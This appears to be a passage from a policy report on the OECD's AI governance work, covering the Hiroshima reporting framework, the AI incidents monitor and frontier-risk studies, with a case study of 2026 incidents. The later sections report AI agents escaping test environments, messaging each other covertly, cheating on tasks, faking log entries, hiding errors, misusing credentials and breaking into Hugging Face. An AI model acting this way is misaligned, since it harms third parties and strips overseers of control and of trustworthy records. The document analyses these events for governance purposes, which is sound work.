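In return, the OECD displays the organisation's name and logo on its website, while stating that this is neither an endorsement nor a certificate of compliance. It can remove an organisation that gives false information, acts inconsistently with its report, goes more than a year without reporting or does not reply to a request for more information between reports. But the OECD does not investigate companies or check the substance of their reports, so it depends on someone else to discover that a company has acted differently from what it reported.

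### Which frontier developers reported

The first round produced 25 reports in 2025. Another 31 organisations reported between June and September 2026, and four more reports appeared in November. The full list published by the OECD shows that taking part is common among the leading American developers but far from universal.

| Developer | 2025 | 2026, to late November |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes |
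| OpenAI | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Probably |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon | Yes | No |
| Cohere | No | Yes |
| Meta | No | No |
| xAI | No | No |
| Mistral AI | No | No |
| DeepSeek and other Chinese developers | Not eligible | Not eligible |

Google appears to have submitted a second report, but this is inferred from an unnamed American entry. Amazon published its only report on 31 October 2025, so its next was due a year later under the OECD's annual rule. Eight other organisations from the first round had not submitted a second report either, including the Japanese companies SoftBank and Preferred Networks.

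Meta, xAI and Mistral were all eligible. Mistral's absence is notable because nine other French organisations reported in the summer of 2026, including RATP, which runs much of Paris's public transport. Several very small firms completed the questionnaire, so it was evidently not too difficult for a company of Mistral's size.

A company that does not report gives up little more than a logo on a website, and it avoids the risk that a detailed report will make its safeguards look weaker than a competitor's. Even among the 17 organisations on the task force that helped design the framework, fewer than half had reported by the time of the most thorough outside study, *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026).

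### What the first reports contained

That study came from the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American civil liberties group. The researchers read the 24 reports available by late November 2025 and received 110 responses to a survey of developers, AI users, officials, researchers and public interest groups. They also interviewed people who designed the framework, civil society representatives and practitioners at large companies.

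The researchers recruited survey respondents through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels, so the respondents were probably more interested in AI governance than most people in the field. Even so, about half of them knew of the framework but didn't know it in detail. The study also has ties to some of the companies it covers. Google, Microsoft and Amazon donate to Brookings, and one of the researchers had moved to Amazon's cloud business by the time the study appeared. These ties are less worrying because much of the study is critical of the companies' reports.

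The reports ranged from 9 to 60 pages and were hard to compare. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten combined these with information about particular models, and one focused on a single model. Some wrote as developers and others as businesses using AI built by others. About a third relied heavily on links to other documents.

Bogen and colleagues found few numbers in the reports. Companies said they ran safety evaluations and employed red teams, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses, but they rarely gave error rates or test results. Most also did not distinguish what they were already doing from what they were planning or trying out. This matters for frontier developers because a safeguard, such as a system for detecting runaway agents, offers no protection until it is in use, and readers often could not tell whether it was.

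The questionnaire's wording was partly to blame. Many questions asked whether an organisation did something, which a company can answer by confirming that it has a policy. For example, most companies said they had a policy on privacy but gave little detail about how they kept personal information out of a model's answers. The framework's designers wanted to document different approaches rather than judge how well they worked, and companies answered accordingly.

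Frontier developers were not consistently more informative than smaller organisations, despite having far more to report. Some relied on safety policies they had already published and were vague about how these worked in practice. Telecommunications and IT companies tended to describe their committees and legal reviews methodically but wrote little about frontier risks, which most of them have less reason to deal with.

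Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives the clearest example of answering with links. In its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), more than 30 of the 39 answers do little more than direct readers to other Anthropic pages, mostly its "Transparency Hub". According to the table of submissions that Bogen and colleagues compiled, Anthropic's report was ten pages long, the shortest was nine pages and came from a tiny German consultancy, and Microsoft's was the longest.

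Linking saves a company from writing the same thing for several schemes, and the linked page may contain more than a short answer would. Anthropic, for instance, describes three channels through which its staff can raise safety concerns, one of them anonymous. But a company can change its own website at any time, so a reader in 2027 may not find out what Anthropic was telling the public in April 2025. The OECD's check that links work does not prevent this.

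Links to other documents can also obscure missing information. Anthropic answered the question about recording and dealing with incidents by referring to the section of its hub that covers monitoring after release. Seven months later, the Future of Life Institute (2025) looked for information on a framework for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic and found none. It did find that Anthropic regularly published detailed reports about people misusing Claude. Those reports are valuable, but misuse by customers is a different problem from a model behaving dangerously on its own.

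### Evidence of benefits

The OECD takes a more favourable view of the first 19 reports. When it published them, it said they offered "unprecedented transparency" about how leading developers manage risks. The claim is defensible in one sense, since no earlier intergovernmental scheme had collected answers to the same questions from so many AI companies. But much of what the frontier developers provided was already public.

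In September 2025 the OECD followed this with an analysis of 20 reports, *How are AI developers managing risks?* (Perset and Fialho Esposito, 2025). It concluded that leading developers were taking "significant steps" to make their systems more robust and secure, and that many organisations were developing more sophisticated ways to evaluate risks, including adversarial testing and AI tools that help people understand a model's behaviour. The analysis relied on the companies' own descriptions, which the OECD had not verified, so it is much weaker evidence of what companies did than of what they considered worth reporting.

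Reporting seems to have helped some participants internally. *Reporting Framework*, by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, says that participants described several such benefits in their feedback. Bogen and colleagues explain that to answer the questions, a company has to find out which team is responsible for what, collect policies from different departments and agree on common terms, and may notice gaps along the way. They think the exercise could encourage organisations with less developed procedures to improve them. They expect it mainly to force different teams to take stock and coordinate in organisations with sophisticated procedures. Frontier developers mostly have sophisticated procedures already, so they probably have less to gain.

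Researchers at the University of Tokyo interviewed 11 participating organisations, mostly Japanese companies along with four American ones. According to Bogen and colleagues' summary, the organisations took part for varied reasons, worried about the trade-off between flexible and standardised reporting, and objected when the researchers proposed scoring or ranking the reports.

The objection is understandable, because Korea's Fayston Preparatory School has reported in both rounds, and a single scale would make little sense for both a school and Microsoft. But it also protects companies from comparisons that could put pressure on them. Having better safeguards than its competitors does little for a developer's reputation if readers cannot see the difference.

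Both the OECD and the Tokyo researchers drew on organisations that had chosen to report, which are likely to think better of the process than those that did not. Bogen and colleagues tried to correct for this by including outsiders. They also asked reporting organisations whether taking part had encouraged changes to their policies. This is the most direct test of whether the framework affects conduct, but they do not report how many organisations gave each answer or name a frontier developer that changed a safeguard as a result.

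Even a new safeguard described in a report might have a cause other than the reporting framework. According to *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?* (Hersey, 2025), a commentary for the regulatory news service MLex, the OECD's analysis appears to show companies citing EU legislation as an influence on how they govern AI. A company that expects to face the AI Act may prepare the documents the Act requires and reuse them for the OECD, in which case the voluntary scheme did not produce them.

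### What version 2.0 changed

The OECD revised the questionnaire in 2026, keeping the seven themes and adding questions about AI agents. The new version combines tick-box answers with written explanations in several places, so that readers can count how many organisations report a practice and see how each one carries it out. The OECD's *Bridging frameworks* explains how the new version relates to the EU's AI Act.

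Tick boxes make answers easier to count and companies easier to hold accountable. If a company ticks a box confirming that it uses a particular control, a former employee or an investigator can show if that claim is false, whereas two paragraphs about its "commitment to robust oversight" contain nothing specific enough to disprove.

The other main aim was to attract more participants, especially smaller companies. Bogen and colleagues had recommended a separate, lighter questionnaire for organisations with limited capacity, so that the OECD would not have to lower its expectations for everyone else. The OECD instead used one simplified version, which made it easier for small firms to take part but missed an opportunity to demand more from the largest developers.

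Fifteen of the 31 organisations that reported between June and September 2026 were new, but Cohere was the only well-known developer of large general-purpose models among the fifteen. No French organisation reported in 2025, but nine did in 2026, while France held the G7 presidency, which suggests that governments can recruit participants when they try. That makes the absence of Mistral, and of Meta and xAI in the United States, look more like a choice than an oversight.

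The OECD's *Governing agentic AI*, published on 1 December 2026, contains the first findings about agents. Of the 31 organisations, 26 build or use them.

| Reported practice | Organisations, out of 26 |
|---|---|
| Specific ways of identifying risks from agents' abilities | 20 |
| An account of how they deal with agents in managing risks over a system's life | 16 |
| Risk assessments that cover the agent's tools, data, connections and surroundings as well as the model | 8 |

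The last figure matters most for frontier risks, because the harm an agent can do depends heavily on what it can access. A model that only answers questions in a closed test cannot write to an outside website, but it might if given internet access and a password. An organisation that assesses only the model could miss this danger. One of the firms that looked at the wider system was a micro-enterprise, so cost does not fully explain why so few others reported doing the same.

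The reports come from organisations as different as OpenAI, a public transport operator and an online advertising company, so these figures don't show what frontier developers in particular do. An organisation might also assess its agents' connections without reporting it. But six of the 26 reported no specific way of identifying risks from agents, even though the new version includes a direct question about such risks.

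Version 2.0 did not introduce outside checks. The OECD still states that it does not "review, screen, verify, or redact" reports before publishing them. As a modest step towards such checks, Bogen and colleagues had proposed that companies indicate which parts of a report an independent auditor had examined, who the auditor was and what the audit found. They also suggested that organisations could update their reports after a large jump in capability or a major incident instead of waiting for the next annual cycle. The OECD plans another full analysis, based on reports submitted by 15 January 2027.

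### OpenAI's answers and the incidents of 2026

OpenAI's first report lets readers compare a frontier developer's answers with later events. The *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) describes how the company recorded incidents, investigated them and decided whom to tell. It was OpenAI's public account to the OECD when the company's agents caused a series of incidents in 2026.

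In one of these, OpenAI agents used websites that anyone can edit as improvised message boards. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that outside researchers found about 17,000 posts on a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The researchers reconstructed the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history and published their findings on 4 September. OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the episode. Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026) reports that the company also said such incidents called for more openness.

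Eleven days later, OpenAI published six more cases, the first under its own new disclosure framework (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). They occurred during training and evaluation and involved unreleased models. Kanchwala's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework* reports that some models hid errors, misused credentials or moved files online.

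| Subject | OpenAI's answer in April 2025 | What became public in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Recording incidents | Internal processes log "significant reported incidents" and look for their causes | OpenAI was introducing a new internal process for reporting safety issues |
| Telling the public | Public posts about "incidents with broader impact", when appropriate | OpenAI had not disclosed the wiki incident before outsiders did |
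| Monitoring agents | Real-time systems "track and enforce safe behavior" | Agents had filled an outside wiki with thousands of posts |
| Testing unreleased models | Some tests take place in restricted environments with logging and monitoring | Unreleased models had misused credentials and moved files online |

None of this proves that OpenAI's answers were false. It had promised only to publish incidents when it judged this appropriate, and to balance openness against security and confidentiality. A company could keep almost any incident secret without breaking that promise. OpenAI may also have been monitoring its agents as it described, since a monitoring system can miss things.

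The answers were nonetheless a poor guide to what would happen. OpenAI did not define a "significant" incident, set a deadline for publication or name the person who would decide. In describing how it deals with vulnerabilities and incidents, it wrote mainly about customers who break its rules and very little about models that misbehave during its own tests. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports a new process, which suggests that the existing one had been inadequate for such cases.

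A more precise questionnaire would have helped. If the OECD had asked each developer how many serious incidents, including any during training, it had recorded in the past year and how many it had made public, OpenAI would have had to give figures or visibly decline. Figures are easier to compare with later revelations than a description of a process.

By the end of July, the OECD's incident monitor, which is separate from the reporting framework and draws on news articles, had an entry on OpenAI agents that had escaped their test environments and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (OECD's *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026)). Under its own rules, the OECD could then have asked OpenAI for a supplementary report, which would have taken little effort and given the framework a role in the response.

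OpenAI's own disclosure framework could prove more informative than the OECD's because it deals with individual incidents. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* quotes the company as saying it was "past time" to set standards for such reporting. But OpenAI's framework is also voluntary. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that American transparency laws would not have covered these events and that voluntary disclosure "has its limits". Outsiders were able to expose the wiki incident because the agents had left their messages on a public website. They had no comparable way to discover that a model had hidden its errors during training, and learned of it only when OpenAI decided to publish the case.

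## Why have these forums concentrated on present-day AI?

The OECD, GPAI and the Forum concentrate on AI already in use mainly because their members want more people and companies to use it, and because governments have to agree on what the OECD and GPAI adopt. Their economic purposes reinforce this focus. The age of the founding texts is a weaker explanation, since governments revised the OECD Principles after frontier risks had become a subject of diplomacy. A preference for documented harm has influenced what the OECD measures, but OECD staff and invited experts have discussed severe future risks since 2022. Little of that work has reached the texts that governments adopt.

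### Economic purposes and the date of the texts

The OECD exists to promote policies that improve economic and social well-being. Its AI work belongs to a committee on the digital economy and a directorate for science, technology and innovation, as the OECD (2023) explained in the concept note for its expert group on AI futures. Such a committee will naturally ask first how AI affects growth and jobs.

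In its 2024 report to ministers, the OECD said it had originally wanted a Recommendation because a stable policy environment would "foster trust in and adoption of AI". On this reasoning, safety matters partly because people avoid products they do not trust. This gives a frontier developer less reason to prevent a rare disaster than it gives an employer to fix biased hiring software, because customers may trust the developer's model completely until the disaster happens.

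The OECD's economic purpose helps explain its priorities, but it does not rule out work on extreme risks. The OECD has run a project across its departments called "Anticipating and Managing Emerging Global Existential Risks", which included a workshop on AI in October 2022 (OECD, 2023).

The founding texts are also old. The Council adopted the Principles well before ChatGPT came out, when the drafters had mostly seen systems that classify, predict or recommend. This is a fair explanation for the 2019 wording but not for the 2024 revision. The G7 had already asked developers, in its Hiroshima Code, to consider whether a model could help make weapons or copy itself. All seven G7 countries belong to the OECD, but when ministers revised the Principles about six months later, they mentioned neither danger. They added the clause on overriding AI systems but left out the fear of losing control that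 had prompted it.

### What governments wanted from AI

The OECD's questionnaire of December 2023 offers some evidence of what governments had in mind. The OECD sent it to delegates on its working party on AI governance and took the questions about advanced AI from an earlier G7 questionnaire. Respondents chose five opportunities and five risks from set lists.

Seventeen governments answered about opportunities. They put productivity first, closely followed by better healthcare and by innovation and entrepreneurship. Only seven answered about risks, and most of them chose cyberattacks, disinformation, bias and discrimination, and risks to safety. Three respondents added other risks, concerning security, social cohesion, and human rights and democracy, but the OECD did not report loss of human control among these additions.

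These results are weak evidence. The Recommendation had 46 adherents at the time, so the answers on risk came from about 15% of them, and "most" could mean four governments. The lists steered respondents towards dangers that had already been identified. The wording may have mattered even more, because the OECD asked for "the top five risks generative AI presents to achieving national and regional goals". An official thinking about national goals would more readily choose disinformation before an election than a danger that threatens every country alike.

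Other answers suggest more concern about advanced systems. Governments rated "alignment of AI systems objectives and human values" among the important policy priorities, although they ranked governance and responsible use higher. The one government that questioned whether the Principles work for frontier systems also asked for more standards and ways of checking systems. Cyberattacks can be an everyday crime or a frontier risk, depending on their scale.

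The answers on opportunities fit the explanation that members mainly want AI adopted. The share of firms in OECD countries using AI rose from 8.7% in 2023 to 20.2% in 2025, according to an OECD article published in December 2026. Governments can help the other four-fifths of firms adopt AI through training, grants and guidance, even where there is no domestic frontier developer to supervise. Companies that sell or buy AI have a similar interest in adoption, and they supply much of the Forum's income. Respondents to the Forum's risk survey also ranked AI risks much higher over ten years than over two, which makes the subject easier to postpone.

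But a government can want people to use AI and still care about frontier risks. A country that depends on foreign models has good reason to want them safe, since it would suffer from a failure it could not have prevented. Many governments may have been held back more by a lack of influence over frontier developers than by a lack of concern.

### Decisions by consensus

Governments negotiate OECD texts largely in private, so the evidence that consensus weakened them is indirect and comes from comparing documents that governments must endorse with those they need not. The OECD recorded in its notes on the 2022 workshop that participants thought AI could pose existential risks that deserve governments' attention. OECD staff have since written about superintelligence in a paper labelled as not representing the official views of the OECD or its members. The Recommendation, which ministers had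 to accept, contains nothing comparable.

Governments can, however, reach consensus on severe risks. At the United Kingdom's summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm. The declaration was easier to sign because it required little of them, and the host had called the summit specifically to discuss these dangers. At the OECD, by contrast, frontier risks had to compete for space with skills, investment and many other subjects in a text meant for every kind of AI. The need for unanimity probably reduced what governments were willing to say, but the agenda also affected what they agreed on.

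### Documented harm and the incidents monitor

Another explanation is that officials prefer to act on harms they can document. This preference can lead them to overlook other harms, as the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor shows. The monitor began in 2023 and is meant to give policymakers evidence about what goes wrong with AI.

The definitions in *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) are broad. They distinguish harm that has happened from harm that could plausibly happen, and follow an OECD review of more than 30 frameworks, standards and laws.

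| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AI hazard | An event or circumstance in which AI could plausibly lead to an incident | An agent obtains a password, and staff stop it before it does any damage |
| Serious AI hazard | One that could plausibly lead to death, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or other grave harm | An agent gains access to the controls of a power grid |
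| AI incident | An event in which AI directly or indirectly harms people's health, disrupts critical infrastructure, violates rights, or harms property, communities or the environment | Hiring software unlawfully rejects women |
| Serious AI incident | One that causes death or a serious form of those harms | An agent disables a hospital's computers and a patient dies |
| AI disaster | A serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may exceed its ability to cope | A long power cut across a whole country |

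Near misses count as hazards. The definitions also cover AI agents and harm during development, before release, although the example Perset and Aranda gave was copyright infringement in training. They left each jurisdiction to decide which incidents and hazards to deal with.

The monitor relies on news reports. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, it works as follows:

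1. A company called Event Registry processes over 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same happening into an "event". The monitor retrieves the events connected with AI.
2. A small language model removes events that seem irrelevant. A larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events.
3. The models classify the individual articles in the same way. If most articles on an "incident" describe only a hazard, the system changes the label.
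4. Another model writes a summary and records details such as the type of harm, its severity and who was affected.
5. The system compares the event with earlier ones and groups those that belong together.

This is a sensible way to cover a lot of news with few resources. The system examines about 1,000 AI events a day and identifies around 10 as incidents or hazards, although the OECD gives a figure of 30 elsewhere in the same description. The OECD does not independently verify the articles.

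An agent that copies itself onto other people's computers shows why the monitor is weak on frontier risks. If the agent disables a hospital's systems, journalists will report it and the monitor will probably find their reports. If the developer's staff stop the agent the same afternoon, the near miss counts as a hazard, but people outside the company may never hear of it. If the model could do all this but has not yet tried, there is no event to report, and only testing could reveal the danger.

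OpenAI's incidents in 2026 followed this pattern. The monitor recorded the break-in at Hugging Face, which the press had covered, but it could not record the cases in which models had concealed errors during training until OpenAI disclosed them.

When it launched the monitor, the OECD acknowledged that media reports are "the tip of the iceberg", and its *AI Incidents* explains that many incidents are never disclosed publicly. The monitor's first version also let users search for "future threats", but this found articles containing predictions, which cannot replace test results. The OECD is developing a way for people to submit incidents directly, and plans to add court rulings and regulators' decisions. Direct submissions could capture near misses if companies choose to report them.

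News coverage also makes trends hard to interpret. The OECD describes an exponential increase in incidents, but a conference talk on the monitor, *AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026), reported that while incident reports are increasing, their share of all AI-related events in the news is stable. Much of the increase may therefore come from greater use and coverage of AI rather than from AI going wrong more often. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorted reports into 14 themes and found that some, such as child safety or privacy, can gain or lose attention relative to others. Those shifts reflect editors' interests as well as actual events.

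The monitor thus gives officials far more material on deepfakes and discrimination than on dangers inside laboratories, which helps explain why they keep discussing ordinary harms. But the hazard definition shows that the OECD never meant to exclude future harms.

### The OECD's work on future AI

The clearest evidence that the OECD has paid attention to frontier risks is the workshop of October 2022, held before ChatGPT was released. Eleven outside experts attended, including staff of Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI. They agreed that an important step towards human-level AI would come when large models trained by trial and error began to act directly on the world, for example through the internet. According to the OECD, they warned that many risks grow with the abilities and use of AI, so governments should deal with them before they escalate. The workshop shows that the OECD was willing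 to listen, but it is weak evidence of what AI experts in general believed, because most participants specialised in long-term risks. The OECD said it would seek broader views later.

In 2023 the OECD set up an Expert Group on AI Futures. Its co-chairs were Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley; Francesca Rossi of IBM; and Michael Schönstein, a German official. The group's remit included artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could exceed human intelligence across a wide range of activities. The OECD noted disagreement about when or whether AGI would arrive, but said experts broadly agreed that governments should plan for it well in advance.

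The group had little formal power. It advised the OECD informally and met for 90 minutes every six to eight weeks, or about 10 to 13 hours a year, with some work between meetings. Its members identified 21 benefits, 38 risks and 66 policy options, according to an OECD meeting summary (2024), and then narrowed each list to ten.

The result was the OECD's *Assessing potential future artificial intelligence risks, benefits and policy imperatives* (2024). Its ten priority risks include several that the Principles do not mention. One is that companies and countries racing to develop AI may put speed ahead of safety. Another is that AI systems may pursue objectives that conflict with human intentions, with "possible catastrophic consequences", according to the OECD's summary of the report, *AI's potential futures*. The report also goes beyond the Principles in proposing that governments ban some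 harmful uses, require developers to disclose how they built and tested their models, clarify who is liable for harm, and cooperate to stop competition from weakening safety.

Even in this work, the OECD linked future dangers to familiar ones. Its example of a misaligned objective was software that reviews CVs and repeats past discrimination, and it described all ten risks as "present today". This may help officials see why a distant problem matters, but it can also lead them to think that remedies for biased software would be enough for a system that resists control.

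The report appeared in November 2024, too late to influence the ministers' revision of the Principles six months earlier. The expert group discussed a survey on thresholds for advanced AI that same month (OECD, 2025), but the Principles still have no thresholds.

In 2025 the OECD also published a test version of its AI capability indicators, which rate AI from one to five on nine abilities, including language, problem solving, social interaction, creativity and robotic intelligence. Officials can use them to discuss progress without learning dozens of technical tests. But the indicators cover broad human abilities and have no separate scale for skills such as attacking computer networks or evading supervision. A government could infer from a rising problem-solving score that a model is more useful and perhaps more dangerous, but it could not tell how dangerous the model is.

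*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) uses these indicators in four scenarios based on published research, expert interviews and trends in performance.

| Scenario | What AI can do by 2030 | What it still needs from people |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Quickly do some tasks that take a person hours, with reliability problems | Detailed prompts, context and review |
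| Progress slows | Do well-defined tasks that take a person hours or days | Clear tasks, guidance and review of important decisions |
| Progress continues | Do many professional computer tasks that might take a person a month | General direction and limits |
| Progress accelerates | Match or surpass people in cognitive tasks and revise its own broad strategies | Collaboration where necessary |

Hobbs and colleagues concluded that the evidence was too weak to exclude any of the four scenarios, and they also described variations with AGI and superintelligence. The paper is therefore useful for checking whether a policy would still work if progress were very fast. But it gives no probabilities, so it is little help to a finance ministry deciding how much to spend on that possibility.

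The paper's evidence ended in October 2025, and the range of scenarios has since narrowed. By December 2026 leading models often completed software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. That is roughly what the paper's "progress slows" scenario describes for 2030, so a government planning for the slower scenarios would already be behind.

The OECD's December 2026 article on uncertainty deals more directly with what governments should do. Catherine Régis, Lee Tiedrich and Sarah Bérubé wrote it after AI agents from Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and Google had escaped their test environments. They explain that ordinary risk assessment needs an estimate of how likely a harm is and how bad it would be, and that for many AI risks nobody can estimate one or both reliably. They present a guide, produced with support from the Canadian AI institute Mila, whose advice is to make society less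 vulnerable, limit how far harm can spread and keep policies easy to adapt. The article carries the same kind of disclaimer as the scenario paper, so its advice does not commit any government.

### Should present harms come first?

The case for giving priority to present harms is strong. The futures group's co-chairs acknowledged when they announced it on the OECD's website that most policy discussions are about today's problems, and "understandably so", because those problems already affect people's lives and policymakers struggle to keep up. An applicant wrongly rejected by hiring software needs help now. Officials can examine the software, try a remedy and find out whether it worked. With an unprecedented danger, they may spend years on measures that turn out to be useless.

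Talk of future catastrophe can also draw limited attention away from companies' responsibility for products already on sale. A government that cannot investigate a faulty benefits system is unlikely to cope with a dangerous frontier model. Better rules on testing, records and liability would help with both present and future harms.

On the other hand, learning from experience works only if a society can recover from what goes wrong. Suppose a certain kind of AI system has a 1% chance each year of causing an irreversible disaster. The chance of ten years passing without one would be about 90% (0.99^10 ≈ 0.90). Ten years without a disaster would therefore be only weak evidence that the danger did not exist. With hiring software, thousands of smaller errors would reveal the problem much sooner.

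Governments face what Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé call an "evidence dilemma": they can act on limited information, or wait for proof that may arrive too late to prevent harm. Some researchers thought governments were already waiting too long. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023), Bengio, Hinton and colleagues warned of an irreversible loss of human control and argued that existing governance efforts barely dealt with autonomous systems.

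One objection is that this argument could justify almost any restriction, since nobody can prove that an imagined disaster is impossible. The objection is strong against expensive and permanent measures based on speculation alone, but much weaker against measures that produce evidence, such as testing models for dangerous abilities or reporting near misses, because governments can relax these if the danger proves small. The agent escapes of 2026 also weaken the objection because they show that systems can get past controls their developers relied on, although they do not prove that a catastrophe is likely.

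The OECD can therefore reasonably spend most of its time on present harms, since it has the data and the members to deal with them. But the importance of these harms does not justify governments as a whole waiting for a disaster caused by frontier AI before they prepare for one.

### The summits, safety institutes and the International AI Safety Report

Governments took up frontier risks mostly through newer arrangements. The OECD recorded in its 2024 report that the summit at Bletchley Park led to a review of the scientific evidence and a British AI Safety Institute to research advanced AI. Other governments, including those of the United States and Japan, set up similar institutes. Summits followed in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi.

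The scientific review became the International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. More than 100 experts prepared the 2026 edition, with support from over 30 countries and international organisations, according to the OECD's *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*. The report found that tests of AI often fail to predict how systems perform in the real world. This can happen when a model's scores are inflated or the test differs too much from actual use. An OECD indicator based on such tests would have the same weakness.

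Experts move between these arrangements and the OECD. The futures group discussed the scientific review in November 2024. Hamish Hobbs and colleagues consulted Bengio, members of the Safety Report's writing team, and an expert from the British institute, now called the AI Security Institute. Hobbs, their paper's main drafter, had attended the 2022 workshop as an adviser to a charitable funder. So the OECD can draw on much of the same expertise as the bodies that specialise in frontier risks, but its Principles do not require governments to act on the experts' findings.

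The division of labour is also less stable than it looks, because each summit's host has a large say over the agenda. Britain held an "AI Safety Summit", but France called its meeting the "AI Action Summit" and India chose "AI Impact Summit", with more attention to investment and the benefits of AI. Frontier risks can therefore get less attention when the host changes. The OECD has permanent staff and a continuing duty to report on its Principles, so governments could make attention to these risks more secure by asking it for a chapter on frontier systems in the report due by 2029, or sooner.

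## What do frontier risks require that these forums cannot supply?

Managing some frontier risks requires the power to inspect a developer's systems, order it to stop and penalize it if it continues. The OECD, GPAI and the Forum do not have these powers. Shared principles work well when everyone gains from following the same rule, but they are weak when a developer can get ahead by taking risks that its rivals avoid. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is a good first case because both the developer and outside investigators published long accounts of it.

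### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known weakness that it must use to retrieve a hidden code. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them apart from one another and off the internet. About 95% of those involved in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never planned to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could already use.

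The main outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), written by two employees of METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. It found that roughly 1,200 agents had discovered how to leave each other messages in a tool that supplied them with software, and had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week.

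Many of these agents had tasks that were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents worked out how to produce the codes anyway, but expected an automated scorer to read their records and reject answers obtained by cheating. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, apparently to find clues about how the scorer worked. OpenAI's scorer did not check for cheating, so the attack could not have improved their results.

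| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents leave messages for each other and reach the internet during training | One team at OpenAI |
| 4–8 July | Heavy agent activity crashes the software tool; OpenAI rebuilds it, which erases the messages, and resumes testing | OpenAI's security staff, but not the full significance of the messages |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board | Nobody at OpenAI, as far as its account shows |
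| 11 July | Agents run their own commands on Hugging Face's servers | Nobody at OpenAI |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses a break-in by an unknown AI agent | The public |
| 19–20 July | An alert leads OpenAI to the agents, and it connects them with the break-in | OpenAI |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible | The public |

OpenAI had earlier chances to prevent this. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that an alert in June did not stop the evaluation either. In early July the security team closed the routes it knew about, but the people in charge did not realise agents had been working together. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was happening.

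The agents obtained some private data from Hugging Face, along with credentials for several of its systems. Between 13 and 19 July they also gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its products or its customers' data, and called it a "warning shot". That description seems fair, because although the damage was modest, the agents got past several controls, and OpenAI did not know what they were doing for more than a week.

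### How the OECD's instruments applied to the case

| OECD principle | Relevant provision | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 Well-being | Pursue outcomes that benefit people and the planet | Little practical bearing, since testing for dangerous abilities serves this aim |
| 1.2 Rights and values | Have safeguards against misuse and uses outside a system's purpose | OpenAI had isolated the agents, but they found ways out |
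| 1.3 Transparency | Tell people what a system can and cannot do | Hugging Face announced the break-in before OpenAI could tell it who was responsible |
| 1.4 Safety | Avoid "unreasonable" risks; be able to override a system | OpenAI could stop the tests, and started to on 19 July |
| 1.5 Accountability | Manage risks at every phase and keep records | OpenAI had detailed records, but agents had faked entries in about 7% of those the investigators examined |

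OpenAI could argue that it followed all five principles, and a critic could argue that it broke four of them. The Principles offer no way to settle the argument because nobody has the job of deciding what was "unreasonable". The clause on being able to override AI systems would also have made little difference without a duty to detect trouble. OpenAI could have shut down the tests at any point, but it did not do so for eleven days after the new message board appeared because it did not know that it needed to.

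OpenAI had given an assurance on almost exactly this point under the Hiroshima reporting framework. In April 2025 it told the OECD that its testing took place in environments that "meet high security standards". OpenAI set those standards itself and described them mostly in terms of keeping unauthorised people out, whereas the 2026 incident was a failure to contain agents. A reader could not have foreseen that difference, and the OECD does not check what companies report. It published OpenAI's second report on 2 October 2026, more than ten weeks after the company had admitted its role.

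The OECD's incidents monitor, which relies on news reports, picked up the event fairly quickly. Its entry, *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026), is dated 20 July, four days after Hugging Face's announcement. The entry names no developer because nobody outside OpenAI knew who was responsible. The monitor's software linked the event to the principles on robustness and privacy and classed it as an ordinary incident, not a serious one.

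A later entry, the OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), added OpenAI's role. The OECD's *Rogue AI System Hacks Startup, Triggering 'Skynet Day' Fears* (2026) then misdated the break-in to 22 July, eleven days too late. In September, the OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026) combined the attack with a separate episode and noted that the EU was investigating. Anyone counting entries would have counted the same break-in several times. The AI Incident Database, a separate public collection, is much easier to use because it has a single record of the break-in with a dated sequence of events.

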